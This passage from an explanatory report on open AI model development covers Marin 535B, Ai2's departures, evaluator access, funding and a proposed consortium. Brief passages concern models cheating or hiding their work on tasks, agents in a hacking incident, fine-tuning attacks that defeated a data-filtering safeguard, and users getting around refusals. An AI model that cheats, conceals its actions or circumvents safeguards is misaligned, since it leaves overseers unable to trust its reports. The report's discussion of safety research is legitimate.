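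The gap in ability may be wider, because Anthropic could have used its computation more efficiently. The main safety experiments were also far smaller than Marin's run. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, which is less than 1 percent of Marin 535B's total and about 1/4,000 of 10^26.

The finding most likely to carry over to a leading model is that a model has trouble recalling specific facts that its developer removed from the training data, because this doesn't depend on a particular architecture or on post-training. Removing the facts may protect less in a leading model, which could work out some of them from related science or find them with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that the protection failed when they supplied text containing the missing facts. This failure would probably be worse in a stronger model, because it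 would understand the text better.

Faults in training software and data should also carry over, at least as things to check for, since a leading developer can have a broken data loader or leaked test questions just as Marin did. Google's finding about penalties on reasoning requires less extrapolation because it comes from a leading developer, although from a small run.

The effects on conduct are less likely to be the same size. *Alignment Pretraining* used about 4 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, less than 1 percent of the amount used in earlier training, and no reinforcement learning. Leading companies do much more training after pretraining. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's safety team attributes those properties to supervised fine-tuning. If so, a company's choice of example answers might erase most of the influence of stories about AI, or strengthen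 it.

That result doesn't rule out a lasting effect of pretraining, which Google could detect only by comparing models pretrained on different text. Tice and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models tend to drift back towards behaviour learned in pretraining, and that larger models and more data strengthen this tendency. The effect could therefore be larger in a leading model than in theirs. The published experiments can't settle this because none combines a large model, controlled changes to its pretraining data and extensive reinforcement learning.

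The tests are also limited, because choosing between two written options is very different from spending a day on a task with access to a company's computers. A 6.9-billion-parameter model can't do that kind of work well enough for anyone to see whether it would cheat or hide what it had done. Tice and colleagues used their computing budget for several weak models instead of one stronger one so that they could compare different training data.

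Marin 535B could help close this gap because it is large and its pretraining is well documented. But Dial writes that Marin's first large-scale reinforcement learning runs are still to come. Until then, outsiders can use it to study what pretraining does at that scale, but not how a leading company's post-training changes the result.

### Does publishing a recipe spread dangerous capability?

An obvious objection to open training records is that they help everyone, including people who would train a model for harmful purposes, and can't be withdrawn once published. A group with the recipe could leave out the safeguards, add whatever training text it liked, and avoid months of failed experiments.

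The usual reply is that fully open models are less capable than open-weight models that anyone can already download. Marin estimated that Snowball was behind the best open-weight models of its size, so someone who wanted a dangerous model would do better to start from one of those. Fine-tuning an existing model also costs much less than training one from scratch. Marin's 80-day run on 768 chips took almost 1.5 million chip-hours, which would cost about $3 million even at the price of the older H100s, while each of the fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took 34 chip-hours.

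This reply is convincing for pretraining recipes like Marin's and Ai2's, as long as better weights are available. It is weaker for a new method that reduces the cost of training, because other developers can combine that method with more chips or better data. If the leading open-weight developers didn't already know of a gain as large as the one from Marin's mixture-of-experts design, publishing it could give a dangerous ability to a group that couldn't otherwise afford it, even if the publisher's own model was mediocre.

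The objection is strongest for material that teaches a dangerous skill directly. If a developer published thousands of realistic hacking tasks, with programs that check whether each attack succeeded, anyone with a capable open-weight model could use them for reinforcement learning without repeating the expensive pretraining. Publishing the documents that a biology filter removed would create a similar risk. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed as a precaution. This made their work somewhat less reproducible, but other researchers could still test the main result.

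Openness also has a safety benefit that the objection tends to leave out. People who release open weights can't rely on monitoring users or closing their accounts, so they especially need safeguards that survive tampering. *Deep Ignorance* shows them how to reproduce one and where it fails. They could not have learned either from a company's statement that it filters its data.

Developers therefore have to make the case for publication again for each kind of record and each new model. Loss curves, hardware failures and the names of ordinary web datasets add very little risk. Before releasing hacking tasks or a method that greatly improves efficiency, a developer should compare its work with what is already public, and expect the result to change if open models catch up with closed ones.

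### Letting evaluators in privately

Some evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, but a developer can still show it to independent evaluators.

| | Publication | Private access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can examine the evidence | Anyone with the skill and the computing power | People the developer admits |
| Unreleased models and internal use | Rarely covered | Covered if the developer agrees |
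| Hazardous test results and security weaknesses | Often unsafe to include | Possible under confidentiality |
| Tests that researchers invent later | Possible on saved checkpoints | Possible only while access lasts |
| Repeating another evaluator's work | Possible | Requires the developer's permission |

METR has published two studies that outsiders couldn't do with public records. One assessed how far AI had accelerated research at Anthropic in October 2026. The other investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in an earlier hacking incident involving Hugging Face. Marin's records, however complete, could not support comparable studies of Anthropic or OpenAI, because the questions are about those companies' own models and staff.

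The depth of private access varies widely. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about Anthropic's 2024 release, infers that the UK's AI Safety Institute had only shallow access to that model, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. The post notes that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. When a model refuses a dangerous request, a tester with shallow access can't tell whether it has the knowledge to answer. If it does, users who later find a way around the refusal may obtain that knowledge.

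For models like Astra, private access seems the better way to test dangerous abilities and security, because publishing the weights would remove most of the safeguards under test. Publication is better for claims that many people should be able to challenge, such as how a filter works or whether a change in the data improves behaviour. Most companies could also do more of both. They could give evaluators private access to checkpoints and reinforcement learning records, and publish how long the evaluators had, which versions they tested, whether they could switch off the safeguards, and whether the company could edit their findings.

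## Why some developers publish the process and most do not

Any company that trains a large model already has most of the records an outsider would want, because its own engineers need the logs, checkpoints and test results. Whether it publishes them depends on what it hopes to gain, what it fears losing and who pays for the work. People who favour publication usually give several reasons, but these call for different amounts of openness, and releasing the weights alone would satisfy some of them.

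### Scientific progress

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers need the data, code and checkpoints behind a model, as well as its answers, to reproduce results and test the developer's claims. Its best example is a study by Arb Research and several universities, which used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate checkpoints to show that paraphrased benchmark questions can make models appear to improve more than they have. The researchers couldn't have done this with the final weights alone, because they had to know which paraphrases the model had trained on.

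In *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, director James Landay points out that the transformer, the design behind most large language models, came from published research that other laboratories could examine and improve. But that research described a method and its results, and others could build on it without a log of every failed experiment. Landay's history is a good reason to publish new methods. The case for publishing whole runs is strongest when the question is about one model's past, such as whether its training data included the questions it was later tested on.

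Open development can also be faster than academic publishing. In *Meet Our Team*, Bushwick (2026) interviewed Gonzalo Benegas, who left academia for Open Athena and trains models on DNA. He likes sharing results immediately instead of waiting for peer review, but this means nobody independent has checked the results when they appear. Readers can repeat a small experiment, but few have the hundreds of chips that a large one needs.

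### Participation, and how much of it there has been

Percy Liang and David Hall started Marin partly to let more people help build large models. According to Huxiu, they asked in their May 2025 announcement whether people could study and build these models together, as they do open-source software, when a few companies hold most of the computing power and keep their training recipes secret.

Few outsiders have helped build Marin's models so far, despite public interest in the project. Liang's post about the 535B launch had more than 800,000 views. Outsiders such as Luca Soldaini of Ai2 gave advice during earlier runs, but the first substantial contributions from outside Open Athena and Stanford came with Snowball, 17 months after the announcement, and Feuer credits three people by name.

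Testing a change takes far more computation in a large training run than in most software. A programmer can test a bug fix on a laptop in minutes. Someone who disagrees with the choice of optimizer for the 535B model can say so in the public thread, but only the people with the chips can test an alternative, and they could do the full run only once. All three contributors Feuer names worked on post-training, where an experiment takes a small fraction of the computation. Three people are too few to prove a pattern, but it would make sense for participation to grow first where experiments need less computation.

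Developers have had much more success reusing each other's work than building together. Marin built its post-training software on two open-source projects, SkyRL and Harbor, and trained on datasets that other laboratories had published. It could use all of this without the other developers joining the project.

Working in public can also help contributors get credit. Hall complains that papers on large models often have such long author lists that readers can't tell who did what. His launch note therefore describes individual contributions, such as how Isaac Hodes reduced a sprawling set of experiments to a handful of questions. A student looking for a job may benefit more from a public thread that credits her with an idea than from being listed as the two-hundredth author of a paper.

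### Accountability and shared engineering knowledge

David Siegel, Open Athena's founder and chairman, makes the accountability argument: "The frontier of AI shouldn't be built inside a black box." Landay similarly says that open weights amount only to "open distribution".

Voluntary publication works worst where accountability matters most. The companies with the most widely used models publish the least, and a published log doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Siegel's argument therefore better supports legal duties, or private access for evaluators, than hoping that more companies will imitate Marin. Regulators can still point to Marin, where a ten-person team kept a dated list of every change to a run, if a company tells them that doing so would be impractical.

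People can also learn how to train models from open runs. Huxiu notes that most groups could never repeat the 535B run, but could use what it shows about dropped tokens, unstable gradients and the use of JAX on Nvidia chips. Marin's records are scattered, so Open Athena recommends mumwelt, a command-line tool for asking questions about them.

Readers of these lessons should compare several accounts of the same run. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) presents the 32B model as evidence of what a small team can do, and says that one person kept the run moving on most days. Hall later said of that run that one full-time employee "is actually not enough". Both statements can be true, but the second is more useful to a university group planning its own run. The lessons also go out of date. Marin had to move all its software to another company's chips about a year after the 32B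 run.

### Open models and competition with China

In August 2025, Nathan Lambert published *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the founding text of the ATOM Project, in his newsletter, Interconnects. He argues that the United States had lost its lead in open models to China and would lose its lead in AI research too if it did nothing. He calls for at least one American laboratory that trains open models on 10,000 or more of the latest chips.

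The project noted that Chinese organisations had made all of the top ten open models on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. It also noted that the share of new language models on Hugging Face derived from Meta's Llama had fallen from nearly 50 percent to 15 percent, while models derived from Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40 percent. A year later, Stanford HAI still named two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, as the most powerful with open weights.

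These figures support releasing capable weights under simple licences, but not publishing the training process, because Alibaba did not publish Qwen's training data. The ATOM text treats releasing data, code and checkpoints with a model as the ideal, but most of its competitive argument would hold without them. Chinese developers can also use a published recipe. Landay accepts this, and says that if models were fully open, it would matter less which country released them.

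The link to the training process is clearest in the project's remarks on research. Much American work on reinforcement learning used Qwen models, and Ettinger and colleagues explain how undisclosed training data can make such experiments misleading. That is a good reason to want a fully open model, but it would apply equally if Qwen were American.

### Reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason for withholding the process is competition. OpenAI's Pachocki, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, acknowledged that publishing 13 of the company's losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but decided that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. A full recipe would give rivals far more information than those losses did. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* that companies can now earn so much from their best models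 that giving them away is hard to justify.

Secrecy protects this advantage imperfectly, because employees change jobs. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports that Microsoft had already recruited from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Contracts stop employees from taking files, but employees still remember which ideas failed. A rich competitor can therefore gain some of the know-how by hiring them, while a university or a regulator can't.

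Competition also doesn't explain why companies keep old records private. A log from GPT-3.5's training would be of little use to a rival in 2026. If competition were the only worry, companies could publish each record after two or three years and give up almost no advantage.

Copyright explains better than competition why developers withhold old training data, since a legal claim can outlast a technical lead. In its announcement of 30 November 2026, Ai2 mentions that outsiders have used its open releases to study the reuse of human-written text, and a copyright claimant could do the same. The risk of such a claim is a reason to withhold text and lists of sources, but it doesn't explain withholding loss curves, settings or records of hardware failures.

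Of the reasons not to publish, misuse has the most serious stakes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. This warning applies much less to ordinary training logs than to weights. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) accepts that advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to letting a few private companies decide who can work at the frontier. It proposes a research commons with enough money to compete, but rejects "openness at all costs".

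Finally, documentation takes time. Marin's threads and live plots take little extra time because the team uses them to do its own work. Explaining everything afterwards takes longer, as the missing technical report on Snowball suggests. A company would also need lawyers to check the data and security staff to check the logs. This is a burden for a small team, but a company with thousands of employees has a weak excuse for not doing it, especially if it already has to prepare technical documentation for EU officials.

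### Who pays for open runs

Open developers can't recover the cost of a training run by keeping the model private, so they depend on funders willing to pay for a public result.

| Project | Main supporter | Support |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | French state | Supercomputer time worth about €3 million |
| Marin 8B and 32B | Google | Use of its chips |
| Marin 535B | Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation | Use of 768 Nvidia chips |
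| OMAI, led by Ai2 | US National Science Foundation and Nvidia | $152 million over five years |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | The company's own money |

Marin began with 512 processor cores from Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers free computing time. Hall says the Huang Foundation's grant supports Marin's computing over the coming year, and calls it "a pretty extraordinary bet to place on a ten-person open lab".

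These sums are small compared with what the ATOM Project asked for. Running 10,000 chips for a year would cost about $175 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3. OMAI, which builds open models for scientific research, has about $30 million a year for all its expenses, including salaries. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on about 8,000 newer chips.

### Ai2 after Olmo 3

Ai2's recent history shows how quickly changes in funding and staff can affect open development. On 12 March 2026, less than four months after releasing Olmo 3, the institute announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to work at the largest scale. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace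 was the best use of donors' money. He also said work on Olmo would continue.

Later that month, Microsoft hired Farhadi along with Ai2's former chief operating officer and two research leaders, one of whom, Hanna Hajishirzi, had co-led Olmo. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* then reported that at least ten people had moved to Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld and Soldaini, who had advised Marin, were among them. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". The number was small for an institute of roughly 200 people, but those who left knew best how to build its main model.

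By late August, Farhadi was leading Microsoft's Superintelligence team. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft 2.5* that Farhadi is building the company's own frontier models, with self-sufficiency as the long-term aim. The public will see what his group learns only if Microsoft decides to publish it.

Unnamed people with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that money contributed to the departures. Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. The fund was replacing its overall annual grant with money for individual proposals, and these people expected it to favour practical applications over open foundation models. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were already fully funded. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund's strategies were still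 under development.

Ai2 has kept training open language models since then, but the recent ones are small. In October, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models. On 30 November, it released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They come with code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can start from any checkpoint and try a different recipe. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published a day later, describes a research agent with 4 billion parameters. Most of Ai2's other announcements since August concern applications such as satellite imagery, robotics and cancer research. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) describes a $5 million grant, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn an AI weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change.

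Ai2 has not abandoned Olmo, and the new software would make little sense if it had no plans to train another large model. But it does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 between August and early December. Olmicro may be more useful than one bigger model to researchers who want to study how abilities develop, but Marin is now the best prospect for anyone who needs a fully documented model close to the leading ones.

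### What a chip maker gains

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife fund the foundation that paid for Marin's computing. The foundation is separate from the company. In Open Athena's announcement, Huang said researchers need large models they can "build, study, and understand". The announcement mentions no conditions on the gift.

A chip maker has a commercial interest in open models, whatever its motive for supporting them. When a hospital uses a closed model, the company running the model chooses the chips. If the hospital runs an open model itself, it has to buy or rent chips, and so does each university that trains its own version. Nvidia then has more customers and depends less on a few giant ones, which may design their own chips, as Google has. Most of this benefit comes from open weights, because the hospital needs the same chips whether or not the training data is public.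 Published recipes add to the benefit by helping more people train models themselves.

This helps explain why Nvidia can be generous with Nemotron. Lambert told Turing Post that the company was the closest US equivalent to the Chinese open laboratories. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies have also signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Several signatories' interest is limited to opposing such restrictions. Microsoft, for example, supports other people's freedom to release weights but announced no release of its own in its detailed report on MAI-Thinking-1.

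Google has comparable interests. Marin trained its first models on Google's chips, and Google's blog then presented the 32B run as an example of what an open laboratory could build with them. When Marin moved to Nvidia's chips, Marin published software that makes those chips work better with JAX. Each chip maker got a public, working example of a large run on its hardware. Liang also has a commercial interest. The speaker's biography for his talk *Marin* (2026) lists him as a co-founder of Together AI, which sells computing services for open models.

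None of this is evidence that a supporter has influenced Marin's results, and the public record would make some kinds of influence easier to spot. The greater danger is that Marin depends on Nvidia and would have to replace a great deal at once if Nvidia lost interest in open models. Marin's largest run used Nvidia chips and a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive. In one version of the data table, it also used more text from Nvidia than from all other sources combined.

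Lambert describes several ways Nvidia could stop supporting Nemotron as an open model. Nemotron might become good enough to compete with Nvidia's biggest customers. Those customers might build their own chips, leaving Nvidia without the spare cash to fund Nemotron. Or Nemotron might succeed so well that Nvidia decides to keep its chips for a closed model of its own.

### Lambert's proposal for a consortium

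Lambert concludes that companies will eventually have to fund open models together. He expects a leading model to cost billions of dollars to train, which is too much for non-profits and for most companies that only want to use one. Many of those companies would still pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost to secure a model that no supplier could withdraw. In return, they might influence decisions such as the model's size, or get early access to prepare their own tools.

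The main difficulty with sharing the cost of an open model is that companies can use it without contributing. If a hypothetical model cost $1 billion and 50 companies split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million. But a company that expected the other 49 to go ahead anyway could pay nothing and download the same model on release day. Joining would make sense for that company only if early access and a say in the design were worth $20 million to it. With ten members, each would have more influence but would pay $100 million.

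Lambert has his own doubts about a consortium, because training a model takes intense focus on one plan and a consortium would have to serve many companies with different needs. One reader of Interconnects objected that members would share the finished model but keep their best training methods to themselves. In that case, the consortium would produce open weights without an open process, and researchers would gain much less from it than the companies would.

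Early access also conflicts with open development, since members have no reason to pay for early access to a checkpoint that everyone can download the same day. A consortium could publish its plans, curves and failures live but hold back the checkpoints until release. That would preserve most of what makes Marin's record useful and still give members something to pay for.
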